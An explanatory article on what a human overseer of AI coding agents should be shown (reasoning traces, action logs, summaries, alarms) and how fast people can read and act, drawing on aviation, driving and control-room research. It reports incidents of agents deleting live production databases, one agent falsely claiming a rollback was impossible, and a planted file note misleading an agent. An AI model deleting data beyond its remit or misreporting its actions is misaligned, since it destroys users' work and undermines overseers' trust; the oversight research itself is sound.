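# Raw Internal State or Processed Explanation: What to Show a Person Who Must Intervene Quickly

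## What is the difference between raw internal state and a processed explanation?

In human oversight of an AI system, a person watches the system while it runs and steps in when something goes wrong. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers, describes the aim as reducing risk to a sufficient degree. In the report, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues argue that the person therefore needs the power to change what happens and a way to find out what is going on. The power is often a stop button. The person finds out what is going on from a screen, and somebody has to decide what it shows.

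Raw internal state is the material a system works with or records while acting, shown without selection or rewording. A processed explanation is anything made from that material for a reader, such as a summary, a stated reason, a recommendation or an alarm. The choice between them matters mainly because people overseeing AI agents don't have time to read everything. An agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, running commands, editing files or operating websites. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) list what an agent's overseer has to follow, including its reasoning, its choice of tools, the exact arguments passed to them, its plans and the messages between components. All of this appears faster than a person can review it.

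The model produces text, and the software around it gives it tools and memory, handles its passwords and carries out the commands it writes. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) calls this software the harness. A line on the supervisor's screen may come from either the model or the harness, and the two sources deserve different kinds of trust.

### The layers, from numbers to alarms

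A neural network's raw internal state consists of activations, the long lists of numbers it computes between reading its input and producing its next word. A supervisor can't read these numbers, but researchers can partly translate them into text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method in which one copy of a model describes an activation in text and another copy tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. The text is judged by how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original. The descriptions sometimes contain invented details, and each one takes hundreds of tokens (word fragments), which is too many to describe every step of a long transcript. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the false claims with a short extra phase of training. They also averaged activations over stretches of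 text, so that fewer descriptions cover a transcript. The text a person reads is still a model's description of the activations, which makes it a processed explanation rather than raw internal state.

The reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a language model writes while working towards an answer or action. It can run to many pages. People often call it raw, and it is rawer than a summary, but it is already prose and can leave out what drove the model's answer. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, place it second of four tiers: internal computation, the raw trace, the processed trace, and the explanation in the user's interface. Each step from one tier to the next can lose information or add distortion.

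A plan is shorter, and in older planning programs it was a goal stack, an ordered list of goals and subgoals from which the program picked its next step. A supervisor who read the stack was reading what drove the program's behaviour. A language-model agent usually writes its plan as a to-do list in plain text, but nothing guarantees that its next command will follow the list. People rely on these lists anyway. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers took an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

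The action log is the harness's record of executed commands and tool calls. It is the only readable raw layer that the agent does not write. The agent chooses the commands, but normally does not control how the harness records them. The log has two drawbacks for a supervisor who must act quickly. First, it covers only what the agent has already done, so it does not expose the internal state before an action, as *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) points out. Second, a command can be hard to judge out of context. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, observe that a single command argument can have disproportionately large consequences. A command can also look more harmful than it is. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes two coding agents that ran commands to delete whole database tables on live company systems, where both tables were scratch copies that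 the developers had recently made and meant to rebuild.

Summaries, recommendations and alarms are layers above the log, made for a reader. A summary may be the agent's self-report (its own account of what it did, usually the closing message), or it may come from a second model that condenses the trace. *Beyond Training* (2026) documents that many products show such a summary in place of the trace. Li and colleagues warn that condensing may remove hedging, backtracking and self-correction, which are the passages a worried reader would look for. A recommendation tells the person what to do, such as allow or stop an action, and can come from the agent or a separate program. An alarm usually comes from a monitor, which is software that reads an agent's reasoning or actions and flags those that look wrong. The alarm carries very little information, sometimes only the fact that it went off.

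Rawness is a matter of degree, and the word "raw" mixes up how much the information has been selected and reworded with who wrote it. A reasoning trace involves little selection or rewording, but the system being supervised wrote it. An alarm based on the action log is highly processed, though the agent need not have written any of it.

### A database that is not a test copy

In an invented case, a developer asks a coding agent to clear out old test data before a demonstration. The agent finds a database, mistakes it for a test copy and prepares a command to delete it. The agent's trace runs to several hundred lines. One of them notes that the settings point to the live system, which serves customers, but the next line is about something else. The summary on the developer's screen reads "cleaning up test data".

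| Layer | What the developer would see |
|---|---|
| Internal numbers | An enormous quantity of figures, none of which she could connect with a database |
| Reasoning trace | Several hundred lines, one of which gives the problem away |
| Plan | "Find the test data, delete it, run the tests": sensible, with no mention of which server |
| Action log | Earlier commands and the server address they used; the deletion itself only once it has run |
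| Summary | "Cleaning up test data" |
| Recommendation | "Allow" if the agent writes it; "stop" if a separate program has checked the address against a list of live systems |
| Alarm | "Deletion on live system" if a monitor checks for that; otherwise nothing |

The decisive fact appears in both the trace and the log. In the trace it is in plain words but buried among hundreds of other lines, and in the log it is in a compact form that means something only to a person who knows which address belongs to the live system. Everything above the log depends on whether a person or program picked that fact out. The summary accurately condenses a mistaken belief, so it involves no deceit.

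Real agents have made errors of this kind. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) describes three cases from July 2025 to April 2026 in which coding agents deleted live databases. In the case closest to the invented one, in February 2026, an agent at DataTalks.Club relied on an outdated record of the company's infrastructure and deleted the production database and its automatic snapshots. The company got the data back a day later from a copy that the cloud provider's support staff held internally.

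### Four criteria

*Latency* is the time from an event in the system to the moment when the person can act on what the display shows. It includes the time to produce the display and the time to read it. If another model takes ten seconds to write a summary, the person can't start reading it until at least ten seconds after the event, which can be too late. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a practitioner's report of an agent that deleted a production database in nine seconds.

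*Legibility* is how quickly and correctly a person can understand what is on the screen. Speed has to be part of the definition here because the person may have to intervene. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses the word more narrowly. It grades a trace from 0 to 4 on whether a human can follow it, without lowering the score for long-windedness. A separate grade, for coverage, measures whether the trace contains all the reasoning a reader would need to reach the same result. The trace in the database case could get the top score for legibility, and a developer with half a minute would still miss the line that matters.

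*Fidelity* is how well the display matches what the system is doing and why. In one case that Kaya and colleagues collect, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a company's production database and then told the company's founder that a rollback was impossible. The platform's rollback later restored the data. The agent's message was clear but lacked fidelity, so fidelity is separate from legibility.

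*Manipulability* is how easily the agent, its training, its developer or an outsider can make the display misleading. Suppose someone with access to the project's files adds a note describing the live database as a test copy. The agent reads the note and repeats the claim in its trace, plan and summary, but the server address in the action log stays the same.

### Before, during and after

An intervention means stopping, pausing, correcting or taking over from a system while it is acting. The intervention window runs from the first visible sign of a problem until nobody can prevent the harm. In the database case, if the trace is on the screen, the window opens when the line that reveals the problem appears and closes when the deletion runs. If the developer sees only the summary, she sees no sign of the problem, so the window never opens for her.

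When an agent needs approval before it acts, the developer has time to read. If the harness holds back the deletion until she approves it, she can spend fifteen minutes on the trace. But people may not use that time. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who face repeated requests stop paying close attention to them, and the developers in *The Vulnerability With No CVE* had switched the requests off because they interrupted work. Review afterwards also leaves time to read the trace and the log line by line, but by then an investigator can only explain the damage, undo it if there is a backup, and keep it from happening again.

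Zhu and Cai stress that these positions differ in information, delay and workload. A person who approves a plan cannot catch a wrong argument in a later command, and a person who sees every tool call may miss the one that matters among hundreds. They also offer a useful test for interfaces that only look like oversight. If the agent asks after it has taken an irreversible step, the person has been notified but has no control.

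Approval and intervention can overlap. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a benchmark that measures live oversight separately from diagnosis after the fact, halts an agent before every irreversible action and lets the supervisor, here an AI model, replace one of those actions per run. The supervisor is approving a single step but also intervening in the task as a whole. The benchmark penalizes it for breaking a run that would have succeeded and for letting a mistake through. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviews 22 agent systems and distinguishes interruption, which pauses or stops the agent, from takeover, in which the user does the work directly. Both depend on how the system handles actions already under way, since a stop button that lets the current step finish would not save the database.

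### What European law asks of the overseer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor its operation, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, and to bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. The article does not specify whether the overseer should see a trace, a log or a summary. Langer and colleagues note that the Act contains few specifications of technical design and leaves the choice of suitable measures mainly to the provider. They add that it covers only oversight that takes place while the system is in use. Whether a system is high-risk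 depends largely on its use. The National Law Review mentions employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, as well as AI in products such as medical devices and machinery, so a coding agent that tidies up an online shop's databases would probably fall outside. These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them that summer. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products.

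## How much can a person take in before it is too late?

A stop button saves the database only if the developer presses it before the deletion runs. By then she has to have noticed that something needs her attention, read what is on the screen, decided what it means and moved her hand. If the display is a summary, some program has to write it first. All of this has to fit inside the intervention window:

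*time to notice + time to produce the display + time to read + time to decide + time to act < intervention window*

A person who has fifteen seconds to intervene can't use a display that takes twenty seconds to read, however faithful it is. When the display is text, reading it tends to take longer than any other step in the intervention.

### Reading speed and writing speed

Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, with most between 175 and 300. At the average speed, a 60-word summary takes 15 seconds and a 1,500-word reasoning trace takes more than six minutes. Someone reading 300 words a minute would still need five minutes for the trace. These speeds are for ordinary prose, and people probably read a trace full of file names,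 server addresses and abandoned ideas more slowly.

Skimming helps only to a limited extent. Brysbaert reports older estimates by the reading researcher Ronald Carver of 450 words a minute for skimming and 650 for scanning, which means looking for particular words. Scanning the trace would take about two minutes and 20 seconds, but it only works for someone who knows what to look for. A developer would know to search for "live" or "production" only if she already suspected the wrong server.

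The agent writes far faster than anyone reads. Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, produces 55 to 69 tokens a second depending on its effort setting, according to *Claude Fable 5.1*, a page of measurements by the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Assuming a token is roughly three quarters of an English word, the midpoint of 62 tokens a second is about 2,800 words a minute, nearly twelve times the average reading speed.

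Suppose the trace in the database case is 1,500 words long and the line about the live system comes at word 1,000. The agent writes at 62 tokens a second and runs the deletion as soon as it finishes writing. The developer starts reading at the first word.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The agent starts writing and the developer starts reading |
| 21 s | The line about the live system appears; she has read about 85 words |
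| 32 s | The deletion runs |
| 36 s | A fast model finishes a 60-word summary of the trace |
| 51 s | She would finish reading the summary |
| 4 min 12 s | She would reach the decisive line in the trace |

She has eleven seconds to intervene. If she reads the trace, she will be more than three and a half minutes late. A summary would also be too late, even if it named the live server, because it isn't ready until four seconds after the deletion. Readers can catch up a little while a real agent waits for tests to finish or web pages to load, but nobody can keep up with a burst of writing like this one.

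### What a summary costs before anyone reads it

The four-second figure in the table is based on a fast summarizer. At its lowest effort setting, Claude Fable 5.1 takes 2.27 seconds to begin its answer and would need about another second and a half to write 60 words. Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* lists waits of a fifth of a second to more than five minutes before the first word of an answer. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite takes 4.57 seconds and Kimi K3.1 Pro takes 145. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* reports a wait of 214 seconds for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, compared with a median of 16 for models in a similar price range. A model that reasons for three and a half minutes may write a more careful summary, but it arrives too late to help a live supervisor.

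The wait also grows with the length of the material. In *GPT and Claude show different long-context latency scaling*, the research group Epoch AI timed four models with reasoning switched off. The delay before the first token rose roughly in line with input length for two Claude models, and faster than that for two versions of GPT-5.6. Someone who asks for a summary an hour into a task will therefore wait longer than someone who asks at the start, unless the software has been summarizing along the way.

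### When the longer text wins

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates the tradeoff between a summary's speed and a trace's completeness.

Let *f* be the share of problems that a display reveals at all, and let *τ* (tau) be the reading time, meaning the average time a reader needs to find a problem that is there to be found. The chance that she has caught the problem after *t* seconds is

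*f*(1 − e^(−*t*/*τ*))

The chance rises quickly at first and then levels off towards *f*, because more reading can't reveal what the display doesn't contain. In this example, the summary has *f* = 0.6 and *τ* = 5 seconds, and the trace has *f* = 0.9 and *τ* = 60 seconds. Five seconds is reasonable for a summary of about 40 words in which the telling phrase could be anywhere. Sixty seconds is reasonable for someone who scans a 1,500-word trace instead of reading it all.

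| Time available | Summary | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 52% | 14% |
| 30 s | 60% | 35% |
| 60 s | 60% | 57% |
| 2 min | 60% | 78% |
| 5 min | 60% | 89% |

The summary is ahead until about 66 seconds, and the trace is ahead after that. By then the reader has taken in everything in the summary, so the curves cross when the trace reaches 60%, at 60 × ln 3 seconds.

The crossing point moves a lot when the inputs change. The trace overtakes the summary after 132 seconds if the summary reveals 80% of problems, but after only 24 seconds if it reveals 30%. A developer who reads every word of the trace has a *τ* of about 190 seconds, which pushes the crossing to nearly three and a half minutes. The time needed to write the summary reduces its early lead. A four-second delay lowers the share of problems caught by the ten-second mark from 52% to 42%. If the delay is more than 66 seconds, the summary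 never gets ahead, so on these numbers GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort would be a worse choice than no summarizer.

The model's results depend most on the values of *f*, which are guesses. The model also omits false alarms, so a display that frightens people into stopping a healthy agent scores as well as one that doesn't. It allows no time for deciding or acting. It assumes that each further second of searching is as likely to succeed as the last, whereas someone reading from the top finds a line sooner the earlier it appears. It doesn't cover readers who start with the summary and turn to the trace when a word looks odd. It also treats all problems as equally harmful and all readers as rested.

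### Out of the loop

In that model, timing starts when the person is already looking at the screen and knows roughly what the agent is doing. People who supervise automation often aren't in that position. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. A person who no longer does a task herself loses track of its current state and gradually loses the skill to do it, so she is slow and clumsy when she suddenly has to take over.

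The classic account is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about process plants and flight decks. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, who then has to handle rare and difficult moments with less practice than before. The most reliable systems may be the worst in this respect because their operators almost never intervene, and Bainbridge suggests that these systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

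In this account, experienced operators keep in mind the results of predictions and decisions they have already made about the plant, rather than raw data about it. That picture takes time to build, and on manually run plants operators would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to act at once can act only on minimum information. A raw trace can't give that operator in ten seconds the understanding that used to take half an hour, and a summary gives conclusions without the background needed to judge them.

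Bainbridge also argues that nobody can check in real time whether a computer is following its rules correctly, because it decides faster than a person, weighs more factors and applies more precise criteria. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If the operator must follow the details, the computer has to use methods and a speed that a person can follow, even where this is not the best technical choice. An agent that writes 2,800 words a minute is far too fast to meet that condition.

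Attention also runs out. Vigilance experiments found that even highly motivated people can watch a source of information for only about half an hour when little happens on it. Bainbridge therefore assigns the monitoring to automatic alarms, which raises the problem of who notices when an alarm has failed. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve this, since people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are.

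Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument to AI agents, citing research in which developers became distant from the code they had to review and then struggled to fix even simple faults in it. The mechanism is the same as in plants, but the evidence on agents is newer and rests partly on users' own reports.

### How quickly drivers take back control

The best measurements of what happens when a machine hands over control at short notice come from experiments on automated driving. In many of them, the driver reads, types or watches a film until the car issues a takeover request, usually a sound and a message. The driver then has a fixed time budget before the car reaches an obstacle or the limit of what its software can handle.

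*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, nearly all run in simulators, with 4,556 participants in total. Take-over time was measured from the request, or from the appearance of the hazard, to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. The average was 2.72 seconds, but the means of individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

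Much of that spread comes from differences in circumstances. Holding a phone or tablet added 1.33 seconds. Drivers were a second quicker the second time they had to take over. In a handful of studies that compared types of request, drivers responded about 1.4 seconds faster to sounds and vibrations than to a purely visual signal, which suggests that an oversight screen that only adds a new line of text will get slower responses. A larger time budget made drivers 1.35 seconds slower, and the mean of nearly 20 seconds came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown. People use the time they have, so a slow takeover doesn't prove that the driver couldn't have been quicker.

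Two of the researchers, Martens and Zhang (2020), caution in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that individual drivers could have taken much longer than the averages suggest, and that collisions come from those outliers. They add that the analysis covers how fast people took over, not how well.

Drivers need longer to drive well again than to take back the controls. In *Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control*, Schwarz, Brown and colleagues put 20 drivers in a motion simulator and gave them trivia questions to answer on an iPad while the car drove itself. After physically taking over, the drivers needed another 15 to 25 seconds before they were driving normally. The paper cites earlier findings that drivers took about 15 seconds to regain control and up to 40 to stabilize the car completely.

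Pausing an agent is the closest equivalent to grabbing the wheel. It takes almost no understanding, so three seconds seems a fair guess if the alarm is loud enough. Correcting the agent is more like steadying the car, because the supervisor first has to understand the situation. That is easier for a driver, who can see most of the road at a glance, than for a supervisor, who has to read a trace word by word. Driving times are therefore closer to a best case for agent supervision than to a forecast.

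### Buying time with a pause

Bainbridge sorts failures by how much time they leave. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically. If the process can safely run on for several minutes, a person can work out what is wrong and shut it down by hand. If the process fails within seconds, it needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process.

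Unlike a car or a reactor, a software agent can usually stop for a while with little harm. If the deletion is held until the developer approves it, she can take as long as she likes instead of eleven seconds. On the invented numbers above, the trace becomes the better display once she is willing to spend more than about a minute on it.

Asking a person to approve a command delays the agent and interrupts the person. Suppose an agent runs 200 commands in an afternoon, five of them irreversible, and each check takes 20 seconds. Checking only those five takes less than two minutes, while checking all 200 takes more than an hour and risks approval fatigue. Checking only the irreversible commands works only if the harness can identify them.

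In *When Should Users Check?* (2026, first posted in October 2025), Zhou, Roy and colleagues worked out how often an agent should ask users to check its work. They first watched eight people supervise commercial agents on tasks such as booking travel and filling a shopping cart. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. When a result looked wrong, people typically skimmed the history, then went back to the beginning and worked through it step by step until they found the mistake. They then told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the rest. The researchers named this pattern confirmation, diagnosis, correction and redo. In three runs of the cooking game Overcooked, however, people saw that the outcome was wrong but never found the first error, because the agent had carried on and they expected it to correct itself.

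The mathematical model puts a time on each part of that pattern. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step *i*, and the system is considering step *j* for the next check. The expected time to finish the task is

*T*(*i*, *j*) = confirm + P(no error) × best(*j*) + Σ P(first error at *m*) × [diagnose + correct + redo + best(*m* − 1)]

Here best(*j*) is the shortest expected time from step *j* to the end, and the sum runs over every step *m* at which the first error could have happened. Diagnosis covers each step from *i* + 1 to *m*, and redoing covers each step from *m* to *j*. The probabilities come from the agent's success rate at each step, and the model assumes that one mistake spoils everything after it. More frequent checks add time for confirmations but shorten the search for an error and leave less work to redo. The program works backwards from the last step, choosing at each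 point the next check that gives the lowest expected time. In a five-step example from the paper, the first two steps succeed 70% of the time and the others 85 to 90%. A user who has approved step 1 gets confirmation requests after steps 2 and 3, then none until the end.

Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule on 48 people, who supervised simulated agents doing shopping, image editing and Overcooked tasks. Each participant did every kind of task both with the scheduled checks and with a single check at the end. The scheduled checks cut the average time per task from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds, or 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. They made tasks about 29% faster when the error came early and about 2% faster when it came in the middle, but 4.5% slower when it came late. Each scheduled check was 38% shorter than a check at the end, because people only had to think about the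 most recent steps.

A simulated step took 10 or 20 seconds. At average speed, a person can read about 40 to 80 words in that time, which is enough for a short summary but far too little for a trace.

The simulated agents succeeded at 87.5 to 93% of steps, so they finished only about a third of tasks without a mistake, and six of each participant's seven trials contained a planted error. Current agents fail less often, so the same model would schedule fewer checks for them. The sessions also lasted only about 15 minutes, too short for fatigue to build up.

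The larger problem for irreversible steps is that the model includes only time. It assumes that an agent can fix a mistake by repeating the step, which takes only as many seconds as it did the first time, but repeating a deletion doesn't restore the data. Suppose that recovering from a wrong deletion takes a full day, about as long as DataTalks.Club waited for its data, and that a 20-second check catches 60% of wrong deletions. The check then saves more time than it takes as long as more than about one deletion in 2,600 is wrong. A schedule built with this model to save time would drop the check long before an agent became that reliable. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that some errors are irreversible, and suggest that future work explore mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, regardless of the system's estimate of the agent's accuracy.

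## Do pilots and vehicle operators do better with status, advice or reasons?

A display for someone who must approve or stop an irreversible step can describe the situation, recommend a response, or give the reasons behind a recommendation. Psychologists began comparing these options long before language models existed, testing pilots, ship navigators, nuclear operators and, most often, students directing simulated vehicles. In most of these experiments, the researchers know the right answer to every trial and set the automated aid's error rate in advance, so they can count how many of its errors people catch.

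### Four stages of automation

In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens sorted automation by the part of a person's job that it takes over. They distinguished four stages, which also fit the database case:

| Stage | What the software does | In the database case |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Collects or highlights data | Puts the server address of the next command in bold |
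| Analysing it | Combines data into an assessment | "This server is live" |
| Choosing | Selects or recommends a response | "Stop the agent" |
| Acting | Carries out the response | Blocks the deletion |

Software can do more or less of the work at each stage. At the choosing stage, for example, it may list several options, pick one and wait for approval, or pick one and go ahead unless the person vetoes it. The stages are also partly independent. A medical system can offer a diagnosis and leave the treatment to the doctor, or start a treatment automatically once the doctor has made the diagnosis.

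Status displays and command displays are both processed explanations. A status display shows an analysis of the system's condition or its surroundings, and the person still has to choose what to do. A command display shows the action to take, so that choice is already made. A developer who sees "this server is live" has to work out that she should stop the deletion. "Stop the agent" is quicker to act on because she only has to press the button, but she may never learn why.

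### When the aid is wrong

Crocoll and Coury (1990) had 32 people identify aircraft in a simulated air-defence task. One group worked without an aid, one had status information, one had a recommendation and one had both. When the aid was right, all three aided groups did better than the unaided group, and the kind of aid made little difference. When the aid was wrong, recommendations harmed performance more than status information alone did.

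Sarter and Schroeder (2001) asked the same question about icing in flight. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail call for nearly opposite responses, so a pilot who misjudges the problem can make it worse. In the study, 27 pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display about the icing and nine had a command display. Correct information from either display helped the pilots handle the ice. Wrong information pushed their performance below that of the pilots with no aid. The drop was especially large with command displays and in unfamiliar icing conditions.

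With only nine pilots in each group, the size of the difference is uncertain, though its direction matches the earlier experiment. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. On average performance alone, that condition is too strict. Suppose a command display adds 5 percentage points to people's success rate, compared with a status display, when the aid is right, and takes away 30 points when it is wrong. If *p* is the share of cases in which the aid is right, the command display comes out ahead when

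5*p* > 30(1 − *p*)

which holds when the aid is right more than about 86% of the time. These numbers are invented, and the threshold rises if the failures that follow wrong advice are worse than the others, as they would be on an icy approach. But an aid doesn't have to be perfect before a command display can win on average.

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) looked for the same tradeoff in 18 experiments that compared lower and higher degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it covered later stages or did more of the work within a stage. Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each one and used Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 (exactly opposite) to +1 (identical).

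More automation was associated with better routine performance (tau = 0.51) but worse performance when the automation broke down and people had to do the task by hand (tau = −0.34). The tradeoff was much stronger (tau = 0.68 and −0.90) in the six experiments where the added automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people who choose actions themselves keep a better understanding of the situation, and they recommend leaving people some part in the choice wherever a breakdown would be serious.

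A tau of −0.90 means that the order was consistent, but it doesn't measure how large the harm was, and only some of those six experiments measured performance after a breakdown. A total breakdown also differs from wrong advice, because people usually notice when automation stops working. The researchers also checked whether clearer displays of what the automation was doing reduced the effect. They found no sign that they did, but had too few experiments to rule it out.

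### Does advice stop people from checking?

A more recent experiment separated the advice from the information behind it. It used a task that a research group at the University of Western Australia has used in a series of studies. The participant must send one of two uncrewed vehicles to a search area. The vehicles differ in travel time, fuel use and how easily others can spot them, and each mission weights these three qualities differently. A map and a message window show conditions, such as rain or traffic, that change some of the vehicles' scores on these qualities. In most of the experiments, a decision aid called the Recommender proposes one vehicle. It is sometimes wrong because its calculation misses one of these conditions or gets its effect wrong.

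In *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025), Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues gave 142 students either no extra information, bar charts of the system's calculated scores, or bar charts that also showed how the system had reached those scores. Each student did 60 missions with a recommendation and 60 without, and had up to a minute for each mission.

With a recommendation, the students chose the right vehicle more often and decided faster. But they became worse at judging whether the charts were accurate, which suggests that they checked the charts less carefully. These results agree with the icing experiment. The charts alone also sped up decisions, but they significantly improved the choice of vehicle only when a recommendation came with them.

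A designer therefore can't assume that people will decide better if they get the information without the advice. They may check the information more carefully, but this helps most when the aid is wrong, so the overall benefit depends on how often that happens. The wording of explanations may also matter. Daronnat and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing levels and types of situational awareness*, found that descriptive explanations had a more positive effect on participants than prescriptive ones.

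### Showing how sure the aid is

One way to reduce the harm from wrong advice is to tell people how likely it is to be wrong. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested this with pilots who used a decision aid to deal with icing. Some pilots saw a graph of the aid's confidence in each case, while others knew only its overall reliability. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) report in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* that pilots with the graph were less likely to follow wrong advice. Many of them simply rejected all advice the aid marked as low confidence, so they made the wrong decision when that advice was right.

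Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft then tested confidence labels in the vehicle task. Half of their 131 students saw whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and had learned in training that these words meant 90% and 60%. The labels were accurate, but overall they did not improve accuracy, decision time, workload or trust. The students did use them, rejecting 74% of the wrong recommendations labelled "somewhat" confident but only 64% of those labelled "highly" confident. They also rejected more correct recommendations when the label was "somewhat", so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

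The two experiments differed in what low confidence meant. In McGuirl and Sarter's, low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so a pilot who always rejected it would be right three times out of four. In the vehicle task it was right 60% of the time, and always rejecting it would have been a mistake. A short calculation shows where the line falls. If the person has no other information, rejecting the advice is the better choice when

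*P*(wrong) > *R* / (*R* + *A*)

where *R* is the cost of rejecting good advice and *A* is the cost of accepting bad advice. In the vehicle task the two mistakes cost the same, so the line is at 50%, and neither label crossed it. All the lower label could do was prompt a closer look.

If a needless stop wastes a minute and a wrong deletion from the database wastes a day, the developer should stop the agent whenever the chance of a wrong deletion is above 1/1,441, or about 0.07%. Even 99.9% confidence leaves a 0.1% chance of error, which is above that threshold. A label that distinguishes 60% from 90% confidence doesn't affect the decision, because the developer should stop and check in both cases.

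The agent in the database case would not have expressed much doubt anyway, since it had mistaken the live database for a test copy. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft warn that a confidence display can mislead people in the rare cases where the automation has missed information or has no access to it.

Other results are mixed but mostly discouraging. In earlier experiments by Bartlett and McCarley, an aid helped people decide whether an image contained more blue or more orange dots. The aid showed its certainty as a rating, as odds or as a percentage, but none of these improved people's use of it. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) also found no benefit from adding confidence estimates to an aid for avoiding ship collisions.

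### Three levels of explanation

Giving reasons is a more ambitious remedy. Automation transparency is the degree to which a display lets an operator see an automated system's goals, reasons and predictions. Many experiments on it use the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, or SAT, which the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. The model has three levels:

1. what the system is trying to do and what it proposes
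2. the reasoning behind the proposal
3. what the system expects to happen, and how uncertain that is

Each level normally includes the ones before it. In the database case, level 1 might read "delete database orders-2 to clear old test data". Level 2 might add "identified as a test copy from its name", and level 3 "no effect on customers expected". The level 3 message sounds reassuring but is wrong. Level 2 gives the developer the best chance of catching the mistake, because she may know that names are a poor guide in her company. A prediction is only as reliable as the belief behind it, and a stated reason sometimes lets the person check that belief against what they already know.

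van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, searched two decades of research for experiments on transparency in safety-critical work. They screened more than 1,500 articles and kept 17. Eight of the 17 used the SAT model. The overall trend favoured transparency, but the results depended on what the people had to do.

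In six experiments, participants responded to proposals from the automation. In several of them, participants accepted more good proposals and rejected more bad ones when they could see the reasons, with no increase in workload. Showing the reasons sped up responses in two experiments, slowed them in one and made no difference in another.

In five others, participants supervised the automation and stepped in or took over parts of the task when necessary, which is the closest match to intervention. Transparency tended to improve their situation awareness and performance, and often lowered their workload.

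Participants in the remaining six studies only watched, so hardly any of these studies measured performance, and the reviewers learned little from them.

The evidence has other limits. Samples ranged from 10 to 176 people, and 12 of the 17 experiments used participants who were not experts in the simulated work. The reviewers could not calculate an average effect because the experiments reported their statistics too unevenly. A later meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) found that transparency had a large benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed, according to Pharmer and colleagues. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* (2026) reports that the meta-analysis covered 89 experiments and that transparency may also have led people to rely too much on the automation when it was wrong.

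### From a single valve to a whole plant

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2021) reports the most informative experiments for someone who supervises an agent, three studies of licensed operators in a simulated nuclear control room. In the first two, the automation controlled individual components, and the transparent displays showed its activity next to those components or announced it aloud. Operators responded faster to disturbances, detected more deviations and reported less workload.

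In the third, an automated system ran the startup procedures for the entire plant while the operators monitored it and intervened if it was interrupted. The new displays were separate screens showing the current steps, upcoming actions, any alerts and a history of what the system had done, similar to a coding agent's interface. The earlier benefits disappeared, and operators with the new displays did no better at reaching their goals than those who had to infer everything from the plant's own readings. They also detected fewer deviations and checked less of the information.

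van de Merwe and colleagues suggest two explanations. The operators may not have had the capacity to follow the system and the plant at the same time, and the separate screens may have drawn their attention away from the plant. Both would apply to a developer with an agent's running commentary on one side of her screen and the state of her servers on the other. If she reads the commentary, she isn't watching the servers. One experiment can't settle this, and it changed two things at once, since both the scope of the automation and the placement of the displays differed from the earlier ones. But it is a warning against assuming that results for a single recommendation carry over to an agent with a long task.

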